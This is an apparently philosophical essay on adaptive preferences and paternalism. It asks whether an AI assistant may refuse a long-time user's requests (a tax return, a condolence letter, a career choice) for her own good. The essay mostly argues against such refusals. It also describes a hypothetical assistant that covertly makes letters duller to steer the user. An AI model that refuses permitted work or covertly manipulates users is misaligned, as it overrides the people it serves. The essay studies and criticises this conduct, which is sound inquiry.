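The difference affects how sure a helper has to be that a preference is distorted. Suppose an unwanted well does a tenth as much harm as a wanted one does good. A government should then build it if there is more than about a 9% chance that the villagers' indifference is a distortion. Now suppose refusing the woman by mistake would do her three times as much harm as refusing her correctly would do her good. The assistant should then refuse only if it is more than 75% sure that her want is distorted. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds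 is large, and nobody has evidence about a particular person's wants that would easily justify 75% confidence.

Withholding help also makes it hard to check whether withholding it worked. The women of Andhra Pradesh could have gone back to their old habits after the government programme, so the fact that they did not is some evidence that it worked. If the assistant stops writing letters for the woman and a year later she says that she does not miss it, she is talking about something she can no longer have. On Elster's account, we should not trust this kind of contentment, so the critic could not cite it as evidence that withholding help worked.

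According to Begon, someone whose preference is a poor guide to her own interests would be better off if she gave it up and also got what she then wanted instead. The fox needs both to want the grapes and to reach them, because wanting them without reaching them would leave it more frustrated than before. Refusing to choose the woman's career for her does not make her want to choose it herself or make her any better at choosing. At most it leaves her with no alternative, which is much less than the fox would gain from wanting the grapes and reaching them.

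It also makes her do something the capability approach leaves optional, because she has to plan if her assistant won't advise her. Begon notes that capability theorists are unlikely to use the idea of adaptive preferences to compel people in this way. Even those who think some activities are central to well-being mostly accept that overriding a preference not to take part in them would be counterproductive or an unacceptable violation of autonomy.

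Begon argues that capability theorists usually discount preferences because they are a bad guide to what justice entitles a person to, not because they are a bad guide to her own good. A widow near Calcutta who went hungry so that her children could eat may have judged her own interests well, because she cared more about the children than about herself or because she would need them to look after her later. Her contentment would still be a bad reason to give widowers priority for health care. A state can therefore set her preference aside when deciding what it owes her without calling her irrational.

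Someone who wants to discount the woman's three requests cannot use that defence. The assistant does not have to divide scarce help between her and others, so her fair share is not in question. The critic has to claim that she is wrong about what is good for her, which is harder to establish and more insulting if false.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, gives a further reason to hesitate even when the critic is right about the past. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. Some experiences transform people, so that what they now prefer may be better for them than the alternative, although from the standpoint they had beforehand, a different experience might have been better. So even if the woman should have spent the last ten years differently, she may not gain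 now from having to choose a career alone. On this account, the useful time for a warning was before she got the assistant, or early on, when another way of living was still open to her.

The contrast between adding and withholding is imperfect, because withholding one thing sometimes adds another. A French teacher who refuses to speak English in class helps her pupils learn more French. But her pupils, unlike the woman, enrolled to be taught. The assistant can usually also add the ability directly. It could offer to go through the tax form with her, or ask what she would like her sister to know, and then write the letter anyway if she still wanted it to.

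### Whether endless requests are like sour grapes

In the fable, the fox's wants shrink to fit what he can get. Someone who keeps asking for more seems to have the opposite problem, wants that Elster calls counteradaptive. A person with such wants prefers what he does not have, like a farm labourer who prefers the city while he lives on the farm and the farm as soon as he has moved.

The woman with the assistant does not fit this description well. She asks for things she knows the assistant can do, and it does them. If her wants were counteradaptive, she would lose interest in help with her taxes once it was available, and perhaps start to miss the evenings she used to spend on them. Refusing her would be a particularly poor remedy for such wants, since putting a thing out of reach makes it attractive.

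Addiction is a closer match. An addict's craving depends on what he has been taking, not on how many alternatives he had, and the acquired wants and opponent processes that may lie behind rising demands work in a similar way. Withholding is also a normal part of treating addiction, so anyone who takes this line can answer the complaint that the critique only ever supports giving people more. But they need evidence of addiction. The woman might wish she did not keep turning to the assistant, or she might continue even though it was plainly ruining her friendships. A long list of requests shows neither, just as using a washing machine every week for ten years does not show that someone is addicted to it. Even if she is addicted, the idea of adaptive preferences does not help to diagnose it, because an addict's problem is not that he had too few options.

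Nussbaum notes that Elster also sets apart desires that one person deliberately induces in another. If the company behind the assistant designed it to make the woman dependent, the company manipulated her, and her complaint is against the company. Withholding help from her would be an odd way to settle that complaint.

### Whether comfort takes away an option

The best reply is that a comfortable life can also be a deprived one. The rich man's confined wife lacks something that many poorer women have. The woman with the assistant may also lack something they have, in which case the conditions she has lived in were bad.

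She may lack the chance to make a difference through her own effort. Ten years ago, her tax return did not get done unless she did it. Now it gets done either way. If it is good for people that others need what they do, her new set of options does not quite contain the old one, because she can still do her taxes but can no longer do a job that would otherwise go undone. She might then favour leisure because useful effort is unavailable, and her preference would be adaptive under the definition based only on limited options.

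Some people do feel this loss badly, for instance after they retire, but the assistant cannot repair it by refusing to help. If it declines to do a user's tax return, her effort becomes necessary only because it declined, much as hiding her car keys would make it necessary for her to walk. Her effort became optional because a machine that can do the work exists, and refusing doesn't change that. The argument also works much better for some tasks than for others. The assistant can write a fine letter of condolence to her sister, but the letter would not be from her. If her sister needs to hear from her, her effort still makes a difference, and comfort has not taken that option away.

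A stronger version of the reply is about practical reason, the capability to form a view of what is good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Terlazzo shows how a person might lack a capability even when nothing outside her stands in the way. Nussbaum distinguishes an inborn potential, a developed ability, and that ability combined with the outside conditions for using it. For example, a child needs schooling to develop the ability to read and books to use it. Terlazzo argues that for many capabilities the developed ability must also include seeing the point of the activity. A person whose parents had raised her to think only of her own interests, and who had accepted this wholeheartedly, would not be able to care for others even if there were others nearby.

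Nussbaum writes that "persistent deprivation affects the internal readiness to function", and gives the example of a child who grows up without freedom of speech or religion. Going a long time without decisions to make might have a similar effect. The woman might still know how to compare two jobs but no longer see why anyone would bother. She would then lack practical reason despite living in comfort, and her request to have a career chosen for her could meet all of Khader's conditions.

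Terlazzo presents this reading as a problem for Nussbaum, though, and it is equally a problem for the critic of comfort. If nobody can plan without valuing planning, then nobody who can plan could decide, after careful thought, to leave it to someone else. The woman's wish to leave the choice to the assistant would prove that she was unable to make it. Similarly, if the critic calls the conditions of her life bad because they led to this wish, Khader's requirement about conditions adds nothing to her requirement about flourishing.

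The critic needs evidence that does not depend on the request. For example, the assistant might never show the person making the request the alternatives it rejected, or it might give her no way to overrule it. She might be unable to settle small matters when it is out of service. Facts like these would show that she has lost some control over her life, and an investigator could find them without first deciding whether people ought to choose their own careers.

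The amount of help a person receives is not evidence of this kind. Begon discusses an objection by the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that the capability approach dismisses the preferences of many physically disabled people who consider their lives flourishing. Begon thinks the charge goes too far, but she agrees that dismissing all these preferences would be unjustified and insulting. A man who cannot use his hands may need help with more things in a day than the woman asks for in a week and still have more control over his life than she has over hers.

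A want passes Elster's freedom test if the person is free to act on it, is free not to, and knows both. The woman's want fairly clearly passes, because she knows she can have the assistant write the letter or write it herself. Even if her skill at writing has since faded, she began leaving her letters to the assistant when she could write perfectly well, whereas the fox stopped wanting the grapes only after failing to reach them. Necessity therefore cannot have shaped her original want, though it could have shaped what she thought later. If she sat down to write, found that she could not, and concluded that personal letters are sentimental nonsense, that would be sour grapes.

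Suppose her niece, by contrast, has had an assistant since she was four and has never planned anything longer than a weekend. Elster's account would not cover her, because it describes people who give up a desire they once had. Nussbaum observes that Sen's cases also include people who have been used to going without all their lives. The niece is arguably not free to choose her own career in any sense that matters, since she has never learned how. If she asks the assistant to choose for her, her request could meet every condition in the table. But she lacks something much like schooling, and the assistant can supply it without turning her down. It could ask what she enjoys, describe a few jobs and arrange for her to try one.

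The niece might go through all of this and still want the assistant to decide. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, her preference would remain adaptive until she came to value the capability. Terlazzo rejects that result and suggests treating preferences as adaptive when people would be very unlikely to want them after considered reflection in better circumstances. This standard seems fairer. Without it, nothing the niece could learn would entitle her to be taken at her word, while her aunt, who happened to grow up before the assistant arrived, could make the same request and have it granted.

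## The case for judging requests by what they are for, not by how they arose

The woman with the assistant and her niece might both ask it to choose a career for them, and differ only in how they came to want this. Some philosophers and economists think a helper can ignore that difference and should ask what good the request would do and how much that good matters. Economists argued about this for consumer goods some twenty years before Elster wrote about the fox.

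### Wants that production creates

Galbraith, in *The Affluent Society* (1998 edition, first published 1958), asked why a rich country should feel the same urgency to produce more as a poor one. Economists usually answered that people still want more goods. Galbraith objected that a want isn't urgent if someone had to contrive it for the person, least of all if the process that satisfies the want also created it. He thought production creates wants because people want what they see their neighbours have, and because producers advertise. By his figures, American advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987, though not all of it went on creating wants. He took their success as a sign that the wants were weak, because nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. He concluded that demand has no urgency if it would not exist without this contrivance.

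Galbraith thought a want could be worth satisfying even if its origin was strange. If demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, other people would have every reason to help him find some. But if he had raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy the passion only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

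The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). Hayek accepts that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But these learned wants include literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to instil such tastes, and even employ writers to help. If a want were worthless whenever its supplier had created it, all art would be worthless, so Galbraith's conclusion does not follow from his premise.

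One of Galbraith's illustrations supports Hayek. He imagines a humanitarian who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is filling them by knocking down pedestrians with his car. The full hospital is no evidence that the doctor does any good, but a man with a broken leg needs a bed just as badly if the doctor broke it. The town should stop the doctor and keep the beds. Galbraith argues well against praising suppliers for meeting a demand they created, but his argument is a poor reason to turn away the people who now have the need.

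The same goes for the assistant. The woman may want a letter written because the assistant has helped her for ten years, but whether this letter is worth writing depends on the letter and her sister.

Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what people want. He denies that they can, because each producer competes with many others and the customer still chooses between them. He thinks even someone exposed to a single producer would soon learn better from other people's example. Both safeguards are weaker for the woman, because one assistant has run her affairs for ten years and, if her friends all use it too, their example will not correct much. Still, a want that someone deliberately instilled can be for something good. A teacher who deliberately gives a child a love of Austen, for example, has done the child no harm.

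### Dorsey's two tests

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues more generally that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. In his view, anyone who blames adaptation must pass two tests. The explanatory test requires them to explain what is wrong with the typical cases, such as the contented serf. The red herring test requires them to show that adaptation is part of that explanation. If the same fault would be just as bad in a preference that had not adapted to anything, adaptation is irrelevant.

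One possible fault is that the person wants something objectively bad for her. This account easily passes the explanatory test, because malnutrition is bad for people and that is why nobody should take a starving woman's contentment at face value. But a woman who has always had plenty to eat might starve herself because she admires the look of thin models. Malnutrition is equally bad for her, though she has not adapted to a shortage of food. Both preferences are faulty because of what they are for, so the account fails the red herring test.

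The other main objection to adaptive preferences is that they lack autonomy. The fox stopped wanting the grapes without noticing the change, so one can reasonably doubt that his new preference is his own. But a hypnotist could make a man prefer raspberries even when he could have any fruit, and that preference would be no more his own than the fox's. A Stoic deliberately trims his desires to fit his circumstances, so he adapts without losing his autonomy. Adaptation is therefore at most one of several ways to end up with a preference that is not one's own.

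If this argument works for hardship, it works for comfort too. A critic of the woman's request about her career has to claim that handing over the decision is bad for her, or that the wish to do so is not really hers. Either claim would apply equally to a man who has never had an assistant and wants his mother to choose his career. Most people would think him a little odd but would not interfere. The critic should either treat the woman the same way or explain why the man deserves less respect than most people would give him.

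*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, argues that some, but not all, adaptive preferences are faulty because the people who have them change the meaning of the reasons they give for them, which is an error in reasoning. For example, an actor who always wanted "serious" roles might get only commercials and still say that he values serious work, but now use "serious" to mean well paid. Comfort could produce the same error. The woman may still say that she wants to stay close to her sister, but now use "close" to mean that her sister regularly gets a letter. That would be a real mistake, and a tactful helper could point it out. But vanity or flattery could also cause it, so Dorsey could apply the red herring test to this account too.

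The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further. He argued in 2009 that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. A man who became a fisherman because his town offered little else may think it over at fifty and be glad that he did. Bruckner admits that he has not said exactly what kind of reflection is needed. A person can reflect and still endorse contradictory preferences, but requiring her to consider every relevant fact would be asking too much. He also has to answer the objection that someone who aims very low to avoid disappointment wastes her life, even if she is content with her aims.

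Bruckner's standard is at least easy to use. The assistant can ask the woman whether, on reflection, she is happy to have her letters written for her. If she says she would rather spend the evening talking to her sister on the telephone than writing to her, she has appraised the preference and it meets the standard.

### Preferences that may never have changed

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that most of the famous cases involve adaptation. Her argument depends on separating preference from desire. She thinks Elster and Nussbaum understand a desire as something a person feels, such as a craving. She takes a preference to be a disposition to choose. Someone prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A student may therefore prefer Sanskrit to Spanish even if she has never heard of Sanskrit.

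In Baber's view, the fox ranks his possibilities in this order throughout:

1. grapes, and no frustration;
2. no grapes, and no frustration;
3. no grapes, and frustration.

The fox who can't reach the grapes is better off when he stops yearning for them. He has deceived himself, but his preferences have not changed, since he would jump for the grapes if they came within reach. Jayamma, likewise, has spared herself outrage about her work at the brick kiln, but she does not prefer it and would take a better job if someone offered her one. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband because she expected to be homeless without him, and left when she found that her own family would take her in. Baber adds that she would choose beatings over destitution too, and suspects that many people would if they were honest. Even Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, refers to the preference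 for putting up with abuse and adds "if that's what we should call it".

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under pressure. Several employees of a Stockholm bank who were taken hostage in 1973 became attached to their captors and defended them even after being freed. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the kidnappers. Unlike the fox, who would take the grapes if he could reach them, the hostages rejected help when officials offered it. Baber thinks such cases are rare among poor women, as they are among hostages.

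Baber's statistics are harder to interpret. In Nigeria, 44% of women said in 2003 that a husband may beat his wife, and 21% said so in 2013. In Benin the figure fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. She suggests that many of the earlier respondents were reporting the local rules, and that later ones had learned of places with different rules. This is plausible, especially because education and household wealth were the best predictors of rejecting wife-beating. But we would also expect these figures if women's own values had changed, and survey answers cannot show which happened.

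Baber's argument also depends heavily on defining a preference as whatever a person would choose with full information. Under that definition, a want that comes from ignorance was never a preference, which rules out most adaptive preferences. But it is odd to say that the women of Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water all along if they had never thought of it. The dispute with Nussbaum is therefore partly about words. Both would have sent the government programme to the village, though Nussbaum would have done so to change what the women wanted and Baber to tell them what they could have.

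In practice they differ over how much a choice reveals, and Baber's view of this is useful for thinking about comfortable people. A shopper choosing a breakfast cereal can see everything on the shelf and will get whatever she picks, so her choice is good evidence of what she prefers. A person making a large decision about her life doesn't know what is available or how it will turn out, so her choice is much weaker evidence. The tax return is like the cereal, but with the career a helper has some reason to wonder whether the woman would make the same request if she knew more. A person who had never had any help would also be choosing without that knowledge, so this doubt has nothing to do with comfort. The remedy is to tell her more. For instance, if the assistant knows that her sister has kept every clumsy note she ever wrote by hand, it could mention this before it starts on the letter.

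### Origin as evidence of a fault

A critic of comfort can accept all of Dorsey's argument and still care how a want arose. A want may be faulty because it is bad for the person or not her own, and its origin can make such a fault more likely without being the fault itself. Similarly, a thermometer's position above a radiator is a good reason to check its reading, even though the reading may be right. Elster reasons this way when he treats a small range of options as grounds for suspicion, not as proof.

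The reply is right, but evidence of this kind is usually weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the people who ask an assistant to choose their career have lost the ability to choose for themselves, and that 80% of these people have used an assistant for years, compared with 40% of the others. Then 8% of all askers are long-term users who have lost the ability and 36% are long-term users who have not, so about 18% of long-term users (8 out of 44) have lost it. Learning that the woman has used an assistant for ten years would nearly double the probability that she has lost the ability, but a helper who assumed this of every long-term user would be wrong about more than four in five of them. The probability would be higher if long use and lost ability were more strongly linked.

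Direct evidence also makes the past matter less. A family history of diabetes is a reason to test a patient's blood, but once the results are back, the doctor relies on them. If the woman rejected three of the assistant's suggestions last year and can say why, the ten years add little evidence. An assistant that has dealt with her daily for a decade will generally know things like this, but a health ministry reading the answers of thousands of strangers will not. That some of them have been hungry all their lives may be the best clue it has. Sen was mostly writing about officials in this position, which may be why origins looked so important.

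### Ranking requests without a diagnosis

Helpers who cannot meet every request must rank them, and can do so without deciding whose wants are distorted. A reviewer of Galbraith's book in Partisan Review (1958) thought Galbraith did not need to distinguish spontaneous from created wants, because he could simply say that extra output in rich America was much less urgent than a hundred years earlier, whatever kind of want it satisfied. The reviewer added that the same output would become urgent again if America sent it abroad, as wheat for India, steel for Indonesia or machinery for Ghana.

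Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gives a general account of this kind of judgement. Urgency is the strength of a person's claim on others' help, and it depends on how important the interest at stake is, not on how strongly the person wants it. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim on a stranger's help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would demand the same sacrifice from others. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him.

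We can assess this man's request without finding anything wrong with how he came to want it. Even if he has thought about his god for forty years, the answer to his request is the same whether he spent them in hardship or in luxury. Judging requests by urgency is therefore a simpler way to deal with rising demands than a theory of distorted wants, much as a clinic that treats the sickest patients first can ignore who protests loudest.

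Scanlon argues that people seem to judge claims by objective standards, but he admits that the reasons for doing so look inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, one might say that food matters more than the monument because strangers have a duty to provide food, and then say that strangers have this duty because food matters more. Someone also has to decide which interests are important, and that person may favour what people like himself happen to need.

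In *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, the political writer Matt Bruenig (2013) rejects the argument in a debate about whether governments should give poor people cash or goods. The argument does leave a gap there, because the urgency of a need indicates how strong a claim to help is but doesn't settle who should control the help. Even if the man's claim rests entirely on his need for food, it doesn't follow that he must take the help as food. A state that owes him the price of a decent diet could give him the money and let him buy stone with it.

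If we rank the woman's three requests by urgency, her claim to help with her career is stronger than her claim to help with her tax form, because having work that suits her matters more than avoiding an hour of paperwork. Yet critics of comfort would be most reluctant to grant the career request. They think that because her career matters, she should choose it herself, which is a view about what is good for her rather than about the strength of her claim.

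In 1981, Ronald Dworkin used expensive tastes to attack the idea that a just society makes everyone equally well satisfied. His character Louis deliberately acquires such tastes, and now needs plovers' eggs and old claret to be as satisfied as his neighbours are with ordinary food. A society that equalised satisfaction would have to give Louis more money and leave his neighbours with less, which Dworkin thinks is unfair. In his view, Louis is entitled to a fair share of resources and may spend it on plovers' eggs if he accepts having less of other things. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that a person wishes he did not have, which he regards as more like a handicap.

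G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that a person's claim to help with an expensive taste depends on whether they could have helped having it. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford. If Paul could not have avoided his taste and cannot now get rid of it, he has been unlucky, and Cohen thinks others may owe him something for that. Louis has no such claim because he chose his taste.

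Cohen's reply makes the history of a want relevant again, but in a way that favors people shaped by comfort. The niece did not choose to grow up with an assistant. If this has left her with wants that are more expensive to satisfy than other people's, Cohen's principle gives her a stronger claim to help than her aunt, who acquired the assistant as an adult. Dworkin would probably give neither of them anything extra, but he would not reduce their shares. Neither philosopher gives a reason to discount a request because the person grew up in comfort.

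Begon's examples in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* make it easier to see what the critic of comfort can still argue. The widow who goes hungry for her children has what Begon calls a justice adaptive preference, whereas a well-being adaptive preference is a misleading guide to the person's own good.

| Example | Misleads about the person's own good | Misleads about what others owe |
|---|---|---|
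| A hostage who has grown attached to her captor | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who gives up on the grapes | Yes | No |
| A widow who goes hungry to feed her children | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough food and her freedom | No | No |

Nobody owes the fox in the fable the grapes he can't reach. Begon says the same of someone who likes only the kind of music she grew up with. She might gain from hearing more, but whether she does is not a matter of justice.

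For preferences about justice, Begon still thinks it is reasonable to set a preference aside if the person lacked central capabilities when she formed it. A nun who chose a life without possessions and a woman whose community never let her own anything may both be content with very little, but only the second woman's contentment is suspect. What counts as lacking a capability also changes over time. A sixteenth-century villager might have been as ill as one of the widows near Calcutta, and as resigned to it. But he was about as healthy as anyone in his day could reasonably expect to be, whereas the widow was entitled to twentieth-century medicine.

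By this test, the woman with the assistant does not have a justice adaptive preference, because she had the central capabilities when she began to ask for help. At worst, like the fox or the person with narrow tastes in music, she is missing something good, and letting her miss it wrongs no one.

### When help costs nobody anything

Scanlon, Dworkin and Cohen are concerned with claims that compete. Other people have to give something up for the monument as well as for the food, and the money for Louis's eggs has to come from someone. Baber observes that neither her account of preference nor Nussbaum's list of capabilities determines who should get scarce resources. She adds that the list is equally silent about how to share out what remains once everyone has enough for a decent life. Help that costs nobody anything belongs to this remainder. None of these philosophers draws the following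 inference, but their views support it:

1. Urgency and fair shares determine who should get help when helping one person leaves less for others.
2. If help costs nobody anything, helping one person leaves no less for others.
3. A low place in the ranking is then no reason for refusal, because the helper can grant the request along with every request above it.
4. A refusal therefore needs some other ground, such as harm to a third party, the helper's own objection to taking part, or the good of the person who is asking.
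5. Most everyday requests harm nobody else and are ones to which the helper has no objection.
6. So the only ground left for refusing most everyday requests is the asker's own good.

Scanlon's judgement that the man has only a weak claim to help with his monument matters because somebody would have to carry the stone. If a machine could build it overnight on land no one else wanted, without burdening anyone, a weak claim would be enough. It would be strange to refuse him because other people need food, when leaving the monument unbuilt would feed nobody.

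The second premise is an idealisation, since AI systems need chips and electricity. One tax return uses very little of either, but the daily requests of a billion comfortable people could compete with medical research for the same machines. The reviewer's point about wheat for India would then apply, and the research should come first. The woman might have to wait until the evening for her tax return because the research mattered more, and an old man who had never had help with anything would wait just as long.

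The letter to her sister is a partial exception to the fifth premise. One reason is that her sister will be deceived. Another is that people value a condolence letter partly for the trouble someone took over it. If assistants wrote most such letters, receiving one would no longer show that someone had taken trouble, and even letters people wrote themselves would console less. No single request does noticeable damage of this kind, but a rule for everyone's requests might have to take it into account. A helper may also have its own reasons for not taking part, and the philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguishes acting on these from refusing for the other person's good.

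Neither exception covers much of what people ask for, and neither has much to do with the woman's choice of career. If the assistant chooses her work for her, nobody else is deceived, no one goes without help, and the company behind the assistant would probably be happy for it to do so. If the assistant declined, it would almost certainly be for her sake alone.

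## The case that refusing help for someone's own good is paternalism

An assistant that declines, purely for the woman's own good, to choose her career seems to be treating her like a child. But it doesn't stop her from picking a career herself, asking her mother or tossing a coin. Philosophers disagree about whether merely declining to help can be paternalism, partly because much of their debate has been about laws that restrict people, such as seat belt and drug laws.

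### Refusals that forbid nothing

On the most familiar account, paternalism restricts liberty. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, started from Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect themselves or others. (He is not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about plovers' eggs.) His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something if:

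1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Refusing to choose the woman's career meets the conditions about consent and motive, but it is hard to see how it interferes with her liberty. The encyclopedia entry describes such cases as tricky. For example, a father doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in her interest. She had no legal claim to the money, so he has not restricted her liberty, though she might understandably feel that he had treated her as a child.

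One might reply that the woman is entitled to the help. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, considers a similar argument about welfare benefits. If I owe you $50 and repay you with a $50 gift card for the local bookshop, I arguably limit your liberty. MacKay answers that my failure to pay the cash limits your liberty, not the gift card, and that the argument has to assume an entitlement that others may dispute. The woman may well be entitled to the help if she pays for a service that promises to do any lawful task. But she could make the same complaint if the company had refused out of laziness, so her entitlement doesn't explain why refusing her for her own good is paternalistic.

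The liberty account also needs a starting point from which to count losses. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to set out when an AI system's dealings with a person are permissible. Let Q be the set of lives open to her beforehand and Q′ the set open to her afterwards. Let v be her own valuation of those lives, and M(Q, v) the lives in Q that no other life in Q beats by that valuation. One of their conditions is:

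∀b ∈ M(Q, v) ∃b′ ∈ Q′ such that v(b′) ⪰ v(b)

The formula requires that, for each of the best lives she could have led before, she can still lead one that is at least as good by her own values. Whether a refusal meets this requirement depends on what Q contains, which the formula doesn't specify. If Q contains only what she could do unaided, a refusal takes nothing away and easily passes. If Q contains the life she has led for ten years, with help available whenever she asked, a refusal might remove the life she values most.

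Seana Shiffrin's account, published in 2000, avoids this difficulty because it looks at the helper's reasons. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes her definition, which covers behaviour "whether through action or through omission". A's behaviour towards B is paternalist if:

- it aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on what is legitimately hers to control;
- it puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's;
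- it concerns B's own interests or matters that are legitimately under her control;
- A does it because A thinks her own judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect.

*Recent Work on: Paternalism* (Begon, 2016) reports Shiffrin's example of a paternalistic omission. Someone wants help building shelves, and we refuse because we believe that learning carpentry would do them good and doubt that they would learn it unless we pushed them. Our refusal is paternalistic, though we have not coerced them. If we had refused because helping was inconvenient, we would not have acted paternalistically, even though the person would still have gone without our help.

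Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why omissions can count as paternalism. A paternalist predicts how another person will act if he steps in and if he holds back, then picks whichever leads her to act as he thinks best. Sometimes that means holding back. MacKay gives the example of a man who expects a visit from his sister, distrusts her decisions about soda, and deliberately keeps it out of the fridge. She remains free to buy some, but he is still trying to manage what she drinks.

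The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that Shiffrin's definition excludes some refusals it should include. Suppose he won't lend a friend £50 because he fears she will spend it on heroin. He argues that the refusal could not be paternalist under Shiffrin's definition, because he is only controlling his own money. Begon replies that Quong is trying to influence what the friend does to her body, which belongs to her. The reply seems right, and it applies to the assistant as well. Even if the company may use its computers as it likes, an assistant that withholds career advice to make the woman decide for herself is trying to control how she runs her life.

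Shiffrin's account therefore describes the career case better than the liberty account does. It shows that the assistant can't defend its refusal merely by pointing out that the woman is free to go elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the refusal is wrong. That defence would be weak in any case if most people used the same few assistants and all of them followed the same policy, whereas someone whose friend won't help with the shelves can ask other friends.

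### Reasons for declining

Whether a refusal to help is paternalistic depends on the helper's reason. Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert. The host is being paternalistic if he does this because he thinks his guests are getting fat, but not if he is saving money. A helper can also decline for other reasons that are not paternalistic, such as that the help would harm somebody else or that he does not want to take part in what the other person is doing.

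Shiffrin was mainly interested in this unwillingness to take part. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is grossly unfair to one side, and critics call this paternalistic because the weaker party agreed to the terms. Shiffrin answers that a court may refuse because it does not want to help one person exploit another, without thinking that the weaker party is a poor judge of her own interests.

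A paternalist could easily use this defence. The assistant's makers might say that they don't want to be party to the woman's decline. One test is whether they would still object if convinced that the help would do her no harm. A pacifist printer who turns down a recruiting poster would pass, because he objects to the war and not to its effects on the customer. The makers would fail, because their objection depends entirely on a judgement about what is good for her.

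The reasons that remain for each of the three requests are as follows.

| Reason for declining | Tax return | Letter to her sister | Choice of career |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper's time and resources | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| Harm to others | None, if the return is honest | Her sister is deceived | None |
| Unwillingness to take part | None obvious | An objection to deceiving people | The company may fear blame for a bad choice |
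| The asker's own good | Weak | Moderate | Strongest |

The company's fear of blame is a good, separate reason to refuse, just as an accountant has good reason not to advise clients on their marriages. But a company that acted on it would turn away everyone who asked for a career, including people who had never used an assistant, so the woman's ten years of comfort would make no difference.

If the woman adds a line to the letter saying that she had help with the words, the objection about deception no longer applies. The assistant might still refuse for her sister's sake, because it expects a clumsy letter that the woman wrote herself to be more comforting. Shiffrin would count even this as paternalism towards the woman, as when a park ranger stops a climber out of concern for the climber's spouse. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, thinks that this stretches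 the word too far. He argues that a paternalist has to act out of care for the person he overrides, and that someone who takes over another person's badly phrased question at a conference is insulting but hardly paternalist. Fox is closer to ordinary usage, but on either definition the assistant would be claiming to know the sister better than the woman does, and it would need good evidence for that.

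Fox also thinks that a paternalist who turns out to be wrong is less to blame if he cared about the person. This partial excuse would apply to an employee who honestly worried about users like the woman, but not to a company that cited her independence to save on computing costs.

How bad a paternalistic refusal is depends partly on what it overrides. Cholbi argues that we should weigh the benefit to the person against the interference with her will, and that interfering with her ends is generally worse than interfering with her means of pursuing them. If the woman says she wants to understand her finances, and the assistant won't do her tax return until she has looked through it, the assistant is pushing her towards her own goal. If it refused to choose a career for her on the grounds that people ought to value self-direction more than she does, it would be correcting her goal, so the refusal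 would be harder to justify even though the stakes for her are higher.

How openly the helper acts also matters. Cornell compares two husbands of a woman who overworks. One cancels her Friday meeting, turns up at her office and takes her sailing over her mild protests. The other never forces her to do anything, but hides her phone where she will forget it and delays passing on messages from work. Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong mainly because it expresses an insult, that the other person cannot judge well for herself, and so finds the second husband more objectionable although he is less forceful. The comparison is a warning for the assistant even if one rejects that theory. If the assistant made its letters for the woman it writes for slightly duller each month, so that she would eventually prefer to write them herself, that would be worse than openly refusing to write them.

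### Habit and voluntary choice

Many people who reject paternalism would still let a helper step in when a choice is not really the person's own. Mill's example is a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

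The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism into a theory. In a line that Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes, Feinberg lets the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out. By his standards, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person:

- is acting under coercion;
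- lacks relevant facts;
- is in a disturbed emotional state;
- reasons badly;
- has not considered the matter carefully.

Few choices are fully voluntary, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and asks whether a choice is voluntary enough.

Nobody is coercing the woman. She may lack facts about the careers open to her, but the assistant can supply them. If she and her sister have just lost their mother, she may be too upset to decide what to write, and the assistant could sensibly suggest waiting a day. All of this would be true even if she had never had an assistant.

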